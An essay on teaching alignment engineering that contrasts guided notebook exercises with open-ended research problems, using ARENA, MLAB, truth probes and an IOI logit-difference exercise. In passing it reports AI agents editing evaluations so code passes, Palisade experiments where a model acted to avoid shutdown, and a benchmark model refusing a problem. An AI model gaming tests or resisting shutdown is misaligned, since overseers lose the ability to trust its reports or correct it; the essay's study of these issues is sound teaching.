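# Guided Notebook Exercises and Open-Ended Problems in Teaching Alignment Engineering

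## Two kinds of practice and the skills alignment engineers need

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Alignment engineering is the programming and experimental side of the field, which involves training language models, examining their internal workings and evaluating their behaviour. People learn it at universities and in bootcamps, which are short, intensive and usually full-time programmes outside a degree, such as ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) and MLAB (the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp). These courses rely on two kinds of practice. In the first, students fill in the missing code in an instructor's plan, and a program checks the result. In the second, students decide what to investigate, and there is no answer key.

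In its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for people who could call themselves both a scientist and an engineer. One sample project is to train a language model to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and see how well it succeeds. Another is to build tools that measure the effectiveness of new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

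### A working day: looking for a truth direction

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a language model internally represents whether a statement is true. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the engineer can look for a direction in that space that separates true statements from false ones.

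Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. The basic version fits into a working day. The engineer runs every sentence through the model and saves the activation at the final full stop, where the model has had the chance to combine information from the whole sentence. After subtracting the average activation, the engineer trains a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on 1,116 of the sentences:

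p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the centred activation, w is the "truth direction", a list of 4,096 weights that training adjusts, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The other 478 sentences are the test set. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

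The score is nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, and an engineer in a hurry might stop testing at this point. Poulis and colleagues also tried the probe on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". On these, the AUROC fell to about 0 at layers 4 to 10, so the probe was systematically labelling true statements false and false ones true. This would happen if the probe had only picked up whether the city and the country belong together, because it would then be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one. The paper's measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, a direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, compared with about 10% for a direction that ignores negation. In the middle layers, the direction that ignores negation explained more, and a probe trained on the same sentences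 handled negation well.

So the model has something like a truth direction for simple facts about cities at some layers, but it is more fragile than the first score suggested. Putting "Is the following correct?" before the sentence rotated the direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees, and probes trained on simple facts did much worse on sentences that require counting through a list of five cities.

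### Four skills, and which of them a machine can check

That day's work draws on four skills. The first is writing model code that extracts the right numbers from the right layer and token. An off-by-one mistake may raise no error and still produce a probe that looks plausible but is wrong. The second is running experiments, which means keeping training and test sentences apart and repeating the procedure systematically, since 32 layers and the paper's nine tasks make 288 probes for a single model and prompt. The third is choosing questions. Earlier studies had mostly looked at one layer, and Poulis and colleagues could see the reversal appear and disappear across layers only because they chose to look at all of them. The fourth is doubting results, which here meant thinking to try the negated sentences.

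Doubt has its own technique. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts performance on unfamiliar kinds of data ahead of performance on familiar data, because a probe may latch on to features that merely accompany truth in its training sentences. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs alone predict the target, without any help from the model's internals. The ceiling is how well everything in the input could predict it. What counts is where the probe falls between them:

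share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) that had learned to pool the results of simulated scientific studies. When the data changed, the probe score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information. The ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after. The probe score alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had become worse at the task. Garg also rechecked four influential claims about what language models represent, including one about truth, and found that some held up while the input text alone largely explained others.

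Research judgement is skill in choosing questions, designing experiments and deciding what a result shows. Researchers often call it research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines in nearly the same terms. *TasteVal* also separates part of this skill from programming. In its benchmark, a "Researcher", either a human expert or an AI model, describes experiments in words, and a fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to work on one of the eight set problems. On the other seven, it reached scores comparable to the best human attempts in less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.25, 95% interval 1.16 to 4.29). Because the problems were fixed, this result covers designing and interpreting experiments but not choosing what to study.

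People still have better research judgment than AI models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals, then measured how often AI models preferred the same proposal in a pair as the researchers did. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written proposals with the work that research communities later published. The AI agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

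This matters for teaching because AI now does so much of the coding. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that humans are "for now" better at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. frmsaul (2026) similarly writes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI can take the tasks with an easily checked number, while people decide which numbers are worth raising. A course that teaches only code-writing therefore trains the skill with which its graduates have the most help. Students still need to understand code, because someone who cannot read the lines that extract an activation will have trouble noticing that they extract the wrong one.

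### The vocabulary of exercises

A notebook is a document that combines text, runnable code and the code's output. Many notebooks open in a browser through Google Colab. *Useful starting code for interpretability* recommends notebooks to beginners because a beginner can copy one in a click or two, run it unchanged and then start altering it.

In a guided exercise, the instructor fixes the question, the steps and the expected result, and usually leaves some code for the student to fill in. The code the instructor supplies around the gap is called starter code. An automated test runs the student's function and compares its output with a known correct output, which often comes from the reference solution, the instructor's own working code. McDougall's *intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab* teaches one interpretability method with an exercise notebook containing functions to complete,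 test functions for checking them, and a solutions notebook for readers who get stuck.

An open-ended problem has no answer key, and the student decides at least some of the question, the method or the standard of success. Transfer means using what one learned on one kind of task to do better on another. For example, a student who has filled in the code for a truth probe shows transfer when, months later and unprompted, they suspect that someone's deception probe is tracking sentence length.

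Few assignments sit at either extreme. Four questions locate an assignment on the range between them:

- Who chooses the question?
- Who breaks it into steps?
- Who writes the code?
- Who decides whether the answer is right?

This is a home-made yardstick, not an instrument from education research, and it applies to every course described later. It is useful because its questions can have different answers for the same exercise. A beginner who copies a published notebook and applies it to a topic of their own has chosen the question but written almost none of the code. In a set of exercises from Transformer Circuits, the question is fixed, but readers have to construct the answer without a template, writing by hand the weights that make part of a transformer carry out a given algorithm.

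### One task in three versions

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* provides a task that works at several points on the range from guided to open-ended practice. Each puzzle is a small neural network that has learned a toy skill, and the solver has to work out the algorithm it uses. One network reads a list of numbers and predicts the largest. The easier variant is a one-layer transformer that reads single digits.

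A plausible algorithm uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. At the end of the list, the network gives each digit a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a mixture of the digits in those proportions. If larger digits get higher scores, the largest dominates the mixture. For example, if the score is twice the digit, the list 3, 7, 5 gets scores of 6, 14 and 10. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the score, so the 7 receives about 98% of the total weight.

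**Fill-in code.** The instructor explains this hypothesis and gives the student a function to complete:

```python
def digit_scores(W_E, W_K, q):
    """Return one unscaled attention score per digit, 0 to 9.
    W_E: (10, d_model)      embeddings of the ten digits
    W_K: (d_model, d_head)  key matrix
    q:   (d_head,)          query at the final position
    """
    # YOUR CODE HERE
```

The reference solution is one line, `return W_E @ W_K @ q`. A test compares the student's ten scores with the instructor's, and the next cell plots them so the student can see whether they rise from 0 to 9.

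**Starter notebook.** The student receives the trained network, code that loads it, and the instruction to work out how it finds the maximum. Bau Lab publishes its puzzles in a similar form, with a starter notebook and trained weights. The student has to think of looking at attention scores unprompted, and may spend an afternoon looking elsewhere. In a course, an instructor who has already analysed the network would read and judge the student's explanation.

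**Bare question.** The student gets one sentence: find out what a small transformer computes. They must pick or train a network and choose a question worth asking about it. For a network that finds the largest digit in a list, one student might ask when it fails. If each digit's attention score really is twice the digit, then in a list of one 9 and nine 8s, the 9 gets only about 45% of the attention weight and the 8s get the rest, so the network should lean towards answering 8. If it answers 9 every time, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The student has to devise this test and decide how many such lists are enough to settle the question.

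| | Fill-in code | Starter notebook | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Instructor | Instructor | Student, within a broad topic |
| Who breaks it into steps? | Instructor | Student | Student |
| Who writes the code? | Instructor, except for one function | Student, after the loading code | Student |
| Who decides whether the answer is right? | Automated test | Instructor with a prior analysis | Student, then a reader without an answer key |

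An AI coding assistant complicates all three columns of the row about code. It can complete the one-line function instantly, so a student who uses it gets little practice from the fill-in version. In the bare version, it can write most of the program while leaving the student to decide whether the list of 8s was a fair test.

### What each kind buys and what it costs

Guided work gives feedback within seconds, so a student who has swapped two matrices finds out while the mistake is still fresh and does not build a week of experiments on it. Once the instructor has written and debugged the exercise, grading five hundred students takes about as little effort as grading five. Everyone also covers the same material, so the instructor can assume it in the next lesson.

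The function above shows this weakness. Its comments list the dimensions of all three inputs, and only one way of multiplying them yields ten numbers, so a student can pass by matching dimensions without knowing what an attention score is. Better tests would not fully fix this, because the instructor has already suspected that attention is involved and recognized that ten scores would settle a question.

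Open-ended work makes the student do that thinking, but it is slow, and much of the time may go into installation problems or a question that has no answer. It is also uneven, since one student happens to find a tractable problem and another does not. Supervision takes a lot of time because someone has to understand each of thirty different experiments well enough to find its flaw. Even experts judge such work inconsistently. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement, but only after letting researchers discuss their disagreements and keeping only the ratings in which the researchers reported strong confidence. A student's open project will usually be graded through a less thorough process. The student may also never get feedback, and one who trains the city probe alone, sees a nearly perfect score and writes it up has practised drawing the wrong conclusion.

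An instructor could prevent that particular mistake by adding the negated sentences to a guided notebook. Every student would then see the probe fail. But a passing test cannot show whether the skill transfers, meaning whether students would think of such a check themselves when working on a probe for which no one had prepared that step.

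## ARENA: how a research paper becomes a tested notebook exercise

ARENA's exercises descend from MLAB, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran in January and August 2022. According to Redwood's announcement before the first round, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The 28 participants in that round wrote an image classifier (ResNet) and two language models (BERT and GPT-2) from scratch, then loaded weights from trained models into their ResNet and BERT code. This gives quick feedback, because a model with one layer in the wrong place will usually produce nonsense even with good weights.

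Shlegeris explained the design in Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. Participants implemented small things in a carefully planned order instead of reading papers or replicating a whole paper at once. He believed that people learn much faster this way because they get feedback much sooner. A participant whose ten-line function fails has only ten lines to check, whereas if a full replication produces the wrong graph after two weeks, the fault could lie in the data, the model, the training settings or the plotting code, and the original paper may have left out a detail.

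In the closing survey, many participants wrote that they liked the focus on implementing things more than they had expected. It is unclear whether they learned faster this way, since nobody took a version of MLAB built on whole papers. The course also covered little about alignment itself. Shlegeris argued that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people could learn the skills first and apply them to alignment later.

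Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, attended the second MLAB and then quit his job to work on alignment full-time. ARENA's first iteration had five full-time participants. The second ran for six weeks in May and June 2023 and combined MLAB's material with a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton and feedback from the first iteration. The programme now lasts four or five weeks. ARENA scheduled its ninth iteration for October and November 2026 in London, with about 30 places. Participants start with structured exercises in pairs, get more choice of exercises as some weeks go on, and spend the final week on a project, preferably the replication of a paper. Shlegeris advised against starting with whole-paper replication, and ARENA participants attempt it only after weeks of small tasks.

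### From a paper to working code

McDougall explained in July 2024 how he makes ARENA's exercises. His examples are three sets based on published research.

One ARENA notebook covers indirect object identification (IOI). After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early language model, does this. The explanation involves 26 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, grouped into seven main classes. Researchers call such a group of cooperating components a circuit.

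Another set starts from Anthropic's paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. The last set covers function vectors, from research by David Bau's group. When a model reads a list of opposites such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", its activations contain a vector that represents the task. Inserting this vector while the model reads a single new word can make it answer with that word's opposite.

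McDougall avoids starting from scratch. For IOI he began with TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda looks for quick, suggestive evidence of the circuit. For superposition he began with Anthropic's own Colab. His early versions were little more than that Colab with a few lines removed from the code blocks, but later versions differed more. For function vectors he had a demo of nnsight, a software library for reading and changing a model's activations, but he worked mostly from the paper and asked some of its authors questions.

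He then reproduces the core results in a notebook that later becomes the exercises. In all three cases, he did most of this in one intense weekend. When he does not understand something, he works it out and writes himself an explanation between the code cells. He puts the code into heavily commented functions and usually leaves only one to four lines outside them in each cell, so a function is easier to give to students later as a separate task.

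### From working code to exercises

McDougall plans the exercises by asking what he needed during the replication. The section teaches the theory he had to know. If a piece of code required several ideas, he tries to split it into exercises that each test one of them. The notebook also includes the diagrams he drew to clear up his own confusion.

The IOI set shows how this affects the order of exercises. Its main tool is a form of activation patching. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, and then runs it on a similar prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, those activations carry information about the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a more precise version, path patching, in which the overwritten activation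 can affect only one chosen component further on. This helps distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other components. The paper recommends ARENA to readers who need an introduction. McDougall found he was writing many variants of path patching, some complicated. He made the simplest one the first exercise, which patches from a single component to the model's final internal state, just before the model converts that state into scores for the next token.

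The superposition set shows why removing lines from existing code is a poor way to choose exercises. In Anthropic's Colab, the calculation of a feature's "dimensionality" sat inside a plotting function, where a student could easily have run it without noticing. Dimensionality measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, Ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. If two features have vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. McDougall thought the concept was valuable, so he took the calculation out of the plotting code and made it an exercise.

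For function vectors, students first extract the vector in one run of the model and insert it in another. McDougall later realised that nnsight could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to understand the difference between the two approaches. The single-run version became a further exercise, which includes a polished version of the diagram and has students adapt code they have already written.

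If McDougall got stuck on a mistake during the replication, there is a good chance it will become a hint. Each section opens with a list of learning objectives, usually three to six. It should end with a satisfying result, such as a plot or text from a language model, rather than only a passed test.

McDougall finds it helpful that students will be in a position fairly similar to the one he was in during the replication. The similarity holds for the code, but when he got stuck, he had to work out what kind of mistake he was looking for, whereas a one-sentence hint can tell students.

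He looks for topics in active research areas that teach both theory and coding and need little computing power. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential method for finding where a model stores facts, partly because it was no longer a very active area. He also thought students would find it unsatisfying, since it requires carefully executing an exact algorithm and contains few distinct ideas. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a short bootcamp, but careful execution is a large part of experimental work, and students need to practise it somewhere.

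### One exercise in full

To study IOI, a researcher needs to measure how much more likely the model is to predict the right name than the wrong one. Nanda's notebook uses the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each candidate for the next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In the John and Mary example, the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The function averages this difference over several prompts.

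The exercise below is an invented illustration built around that function, not a copy of ARENA's own version. The student receives this starter code:

```python
def average_logit_diff(logits, answer_tokens):
    """Return the average of (right name's score - wrong name's score).
    logits:        (prompts, positions, vocabulary)
    answer_tokens: (prompts, 2)  right name first, wrong name second
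    """
    # YOUR CODE HERE
```

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: "John" (number 0), "Mary" (1) and "the" (2). Two prompts both begin "When John and Mary went to the store". In prompt A, John then gives a drink to someone, so the right answer is Mary. In prompt B, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John. These are the model's scores at the last two positions of each prompt:

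| Prompt | Last token read | John | Mary | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | drink | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A | to | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| B | drink | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| B | to | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Only the scores after "to" matter, because the name comes next. Prompt A gives 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0, prompt B gives 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, and the average is 2.0. For these prompts, `answer_tokens` is `[[1, 0], [0, 1]]`. The reference solution takes three lines:

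```python
def reference(logits, answer_tokens):
    final = logits[:, -1, :]                           # last position only
    pairs = final.gather(dim=-1, index=answer_tokens)  # right, wrong
    return (pairs[:, 0] - pairs[:, 1]).mean()
```

The `gather` call picks two scores for each prompt, using the token numbers in `answer_tokens`. The test then compares the student's function with the reference solution on random numbers:

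```python
def test_average_logit_diff(student_function):
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    logits = torch.randn(100, 15, 50)
    right = torch.randint(0, 50, (100,))
    wrong = (right + torch.randint(1, 50, (100,))) % 50
    answer_tokens = torch.stack([right, wrong], dim=1)

    expected = reference(logits, answer_tokens)
    actual = student_function(logits, answer_tokens)
    torch.testing.assert_close(actual, expected)
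    print("Test passed")
```

This code generates made-up scores for 100 prompts with 15 positions each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens. For each prompt, it draws a random "right" token and shifts that token's number by 1 to 49 places to get a "wrong" token, so the two always differ. The test uses no language model and runs almost instantly, which gives the fast feedback that Shlegeris wanted.

Random inputs can reveal mistakes that a small example might not expose. For instance, a student might wrongly take the absolute value of each difference. Both differences in the example above are positive, so the student still gets 2.0. With random scores, about half of the differences are negative, and the mistake shows up.

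| What the student's function does | Result on the small example | Random-input test |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the scores one position too early | −0.75 | Fails |
| Swaps the right and wrong names | −2.0 | Fails |
| Takes the absolute value of each difference | 2.0 | Fails |
| Subtracts probabilities instead of scores | 0.44 | Fails |
| Subtracts log probabilities instead of scores | 2.0 | Passes |

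The function in the last row should pass, because converting scores into log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every score at a given position, so the difference between two names' scores stays the same.

### What a correct function can still get wrong

The random prompts in the test all have the same length, so a student can pass and later run into a problem with real prompts, which often vary in length. If a program pads the shorter prompts with dummy tokens at the end, even the reference solution reads the scores at a dummy token instead of the last real one. In the TransformerLens notebook, Nanda avoids this by choosing prompts with equal numbers of tokens, and he mentions padding on the left as a better general solution.

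The test also gives the student no reason to ask why the exercise uses logit difference. In prompt B, the model's top choice is "the", with a score of 6.0. A measure that looked only at the top choice would count this as a failure, even though the logit difference is 1.0 in favour of the correct name. Nanda prefers logit difference because he wants to isolate how the model chooses between the two names, and it largely removes the separate question of whether the next word should be a name, an article or a pronoun. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* also favours this measure, because it screens out components that affect the output without helping to tell the two people apart. Logit difference would be the wrong measure for other questions, such as how often the model completes the sentence correctly.

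An average can also hide failures. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got about one in five IOI prompts wrong (79.7% accuracy). If prompt A had scored 5.0 and prompt B −1.0, the average would still have been 2.0, even though the model preferred the wrong name on prompt B.

The choice of prompts can mislead a student even more. Nanda's notebook uses four sentences, each in two versions, so that each of the two people is the right answer once. The logit difference averages 3.55 over the eight prompts, but in all four sentences it is higher when the right answer is the person the sentence names second. Those four prompts average 4.5, and the other four 2.6. A student with a correct function would still get a very different average if they happened to write only one kind of prompt.

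The eight prompts can't show what causes this gap, because each name keeps its place in both versions of its sentence. The model may favour the second name because of its position, or it may prefer some names to others. Nanda reports that one late step in GPT-2 small raises the score for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". Averaging over both versions cancels such a preference, because it adds b to the difference when John is right and subtracts b when Mary is right. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a larger dataset with the same aim, balanced across both orders of the names and 15 sentence wordings.

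The choice of prompts also affects what a patching experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the second prompt changes only which person gives the drink, patching finds components that track the indirect object. If the second prompt changes all the names, patching can find every component relevant to the task. The code is identical in both cases, so a student has to understand what the chosen prompts test.

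More recently, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, gave models the same task in different wordings and identified the most important connections for each prompt. They found that different wordings activate different circuits on IOI and two other tasks. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the wordings fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. So a student may reproduce the IOI circuit correctly and still be wrong to call it the way GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects.

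### Failed experiments and AI assistants

In early 2026, McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take one or two days. ARENA considers this chapter and the new interpretability exercises from the same period its biggest expansion so far. Some of the new sets closely follow the older method. The set on activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, mostly guides students through an existing demo notebook. McDougall added an extended exercise where students build the central function themselves.

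Other exercises give students practice in doubting results. One set deals with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers sometimes try to control such behaviour by steering, or adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. In one exercise, McDougall gives students a failed steering experiment and asks them to work out why it failed by examining what happens inside the model.

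This is closer to research than filling in the logit function, because students have to come up with possible explanations. But they know from the start that the experiment failed, so they skip a difficult step. An engineer with a disappointing result has to work out whether the method failed, the code has a bug or the original idea was wrong.

Another set of exercises uses experiments by the research organisation Palisade, in which a model acted to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. Students learn to test whether such behaviour is misaligned or has a more harmless explanation, such as the model being bad at the task.

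McDougall has also changed his advice on AI assistants. ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. The reasoning was that writing out details such as the matrix multiplications in attention helps people understand how a model works. McDougall still thinks this is partly true, but he now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster, and do only the exercises that seem worth doing themselves.

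Beginners may not know which exercises those are. For example, a student who hands over the logit function because it seems like a good candidate may not consider which position to read, and then miss the padding problem. How people use the assistant probably matters too. InfoQ (2026) reports that in a randomised trial Anthropic ran with software developers, the successful approaches included asking follow-up questions about generated code and using AI only for conceptual questions.

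McDougall has several reasons for keeping notebooks even if a student could give a research paper to an AI assistant and have it write the code. He has tested the notebooks, so students do not lose time to broken imports, outdated libraries or experiments on models that no longer support them. The explanations, documented functions and tests follow an order designed for learning, and each set of exercises connects its topic to the rest of the field.

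His remaining reason is scepticism about AI agents. They are good at quickly writing a decent first version of some code and its evaluations, but when they revise it, they may change the evaluations so that the code passes. In the logit exercise, an agent could do this by editing `reference` to match a wrong answer. The student would see "Test passed" although the test no longer checked anything useful.

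## ARENA: what participants report and the case for research sprints

ARENA judges how much its participants have learned mainly by asking them. For ARENA 8.0, which ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026, it surveyed all 26 people who finished the programme, once before the first day and once on the last. Both times, participants rated themselves on the same skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The group was unusually academic, with twelve holding or working towards a PhD. Eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

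An optional first week reviewed the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, followed by a week of projects. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Participants built two standard kinds of agent: a DQN agent, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a PPO agent, which makes small adjustments to how it chooses actions. The table compares their average ratings with those of the 29 people whom ARENA surveyed for ARENA 7.0, in January and February 2026.

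| Skill | ARENA 8.0, before → after | ARENA 7.0, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability overall | 3.7 → 6.3 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Identifying a circuit | 4.3 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.0 → 6.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 |
| Building a DQN agent | 3.3 → 7.9 | 6.1 → 9.3 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 → 7.6 | 5.5 → 9.0 |
| Evaluations overall | 3.7 → 7.3 | 4.5 → 7.9 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 → 8.1 | 6.4 → 9.3 |

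ARENA 8.0 participants also felt much more able to build an agent out of a language model (4.5 before, 8.3 after).

Both groups ended up more confident about the particular thing they had built than about the wider field. ARENA 8.0 participants rated themselves 7.6 for building a PPO agent but only 6.0 for reinforcement learning as a whole. That distinction seems sensible, since the week's notebooks had led them through PPO step by step. ARENA calls the reinforcement learning gains the largest of the iteration, which is true of the individual tasks, but the overall rating rose more for evaluations (3.6 points) than for reinforcement learning (3.0).

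The two groups differ partly because different people attended. ARENA 7.0 participants already rated themselves 6.1 at building DQN agents, so they could gain at most 3.9 points, and they gained 3.2. The later group started at 3.3 and gained 4.6. The difference in interpretability is harder to explain this way, since both groups started at 3.7 and the later one finished lower. By then, ARENA had added material to the interpretability week, and some participants reported that they and others got only about halfway through.

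ARENA also asked how many weeks people would have needed to reach the same proficiency by studying alone:

| One week of ARENA | ARENA 8.0 estimate | ARENA 7.0 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Interpretability | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Total for four weeks | 9.6 | 9.4 |

These are guesses about something the participants did not do. One wrote that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than the speed. Without ARENA, someone like that might have given up within a couple of weeks.

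Neither survey had a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place and rated themselves at the same two times, so the ratings don't establish how much of the gain came from ARENA. Able people who had set aside five weeks to learn machine learning would probably have learned some of it anyway. The ratings also don't separate the effect of the notebooks from that of the rest of the program. ARENA 8.0 participants gave the exercises 8.1 out of 10 for enjoyment, the teaching 8.7, and being at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the shared office that hosts the course, 9.4.

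Confidence is also a poor substitute for a test. ARENA asked people how well they could build a PPO agent, but a rating of 7.6 doesn't show how many of them could do it a month later without the notebook. People's sense of the scale can also change during the course. Someone who gave themselves 3 at the start, when they should have put 5, and 7 at the end appears to have gained four points instead of two. To check for this, ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 8.0, most thought they had been about right, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high. Some of the reported gain is therefore probably exaggerated, though nobody knows by how much.

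### The evaluations week

Of the three main subjects, participants gave themselves the highest final rating in evaluations but were least enthusiastic about that week. Only one of the 26 participants chose it as their favourite part of the course, compared with nine for interpretability and eight for reinforcement learning. In ARENA 7.0, four of 29 had chosen it. Participants often found the exercises less polished than in earlier weeks, and they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

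ARENA can fix part of this by polishing the notebooks, but the missing feedback is also due to the subject. During the week, participants decide what threat they are worried about, use language models to generate test questions, and build agents to test. An automated test can check that the code sends each question to the model and records the answer, but it is much harder to automate checking whether the questions measure anything.

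Suppose a participant writes 100 questions, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. Model A picks the unsafe answer 60 times and model B 50 times. The code works, and the obvious conclusion is that A is less safe. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The difference is 10 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −4 to 24, and the two models may well be equally safe. The baseline is a problem as well. A model that answered at random would also pick the unsafe answer about 50 times, so B may not have understood the questions at all. A participant who stops at "60 is more than 50" has passed every test and drawn a conclusion that the data do not support.

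The low estimate for self-study, 1.3 weeks, fits ARENA's own explanation that people could have learned much of this material by themselves. But people who get little feedback on whether an evaluation is any good may also underestimate how much they still have to learn about evaluations, which would raise their final ratings and lower their self-study estimates. The survey is consistent with both explanations.

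### Capstone week and hackathon

Participants get their longest stretch of open-ended work in the last week, when they do a capstone project. They split that week between the project and careers activities, which in ARENA 8.0 included two talks with question sessions, planning for what to do next, and conversations with former participants who now work in AI safety. ARENA 8.0 also had a hackathon, which participants liked because it gave them another chance to run a small research project of their own.

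Six of the 26 people thought the programme was too short, and the rest thought the length was right. Those who wanted more time mostly wanted it to review material and catch up, but several suggested extending the capstone or other project work. After ARENA 7.0, five of 29 found the programme too short and one found it too long. Some participants in that round also asked for a longer research sprint, a small research project with a fixed time limit.

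On the other hand, only three people in ARENA 8.0 and four in ARENA 7.0 chose the capstone as their favourite part. ARENA also asked the 7.0 group for the most valuable thing they had gained, and the 29 responses contained 46 answers. Two were about having built an impressive capstone project, while 14 were about skills and knowledge in machine learning. This is weak evidence against longer projects, because a few days is little time to build something impressive, and the part of a course that people enjoy most may not teach them the most about research.

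### Replacing notebooks with sprints

One former participant thinks ARENA has the balance badly wrong. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, someone who has also been a teaching assistant at ARENA, and now works as a research manager at the research fellowship MATS, argues that the course should consist mostly of sprints. Applicants would learn the notebook material in advance and take an automated test on it. An optional "Week Zero" would cover practical skills such as estimating how much computing power an experiment needs and working with AI coding tools. Four one-week sprints would follow:

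- interpretability
- evaluations
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a problem they want to study
- a topic of the participant's choice, or contributions to open-source software

The proposer argues that ARENA's exercises leave out the hard part of research. The exercises are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests, so participants face little uncertainty and make few decisions. In the discussion below the post, the proposer gives the example of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the programmer picks before training a network. ARENA's notebooks mostly supply them because a day is too short to tune them. A participant can therefore build a working PPO agent without ever facing one that fails to learn and having to work out whether the settings or the code is at fault. This may be one reason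 why people rate themselves higher at building the agent than at reinforcement learning.

The proposal relies partly on advice from Neel Nanda, who recommends that newcomers to interpretability move on to short research projects early. Its central claim is that four sprints would do far more good than four weeks of notebooks. Nobody has compared the two, and the proposer admits to not having really justified the claim beyond deferring to Nanda.

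**Notebooks as a prerequisite.** One commenter calculated that a disciplined person finishing one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The proposer answered that nobody needs to finish them all, because many contain far more than a day's work by design and a few hold most of the value. The proposer had worked through only two of the five large interpretability notebooks by the end of that week, and later helped participants with the others after skimming the beginning of each.

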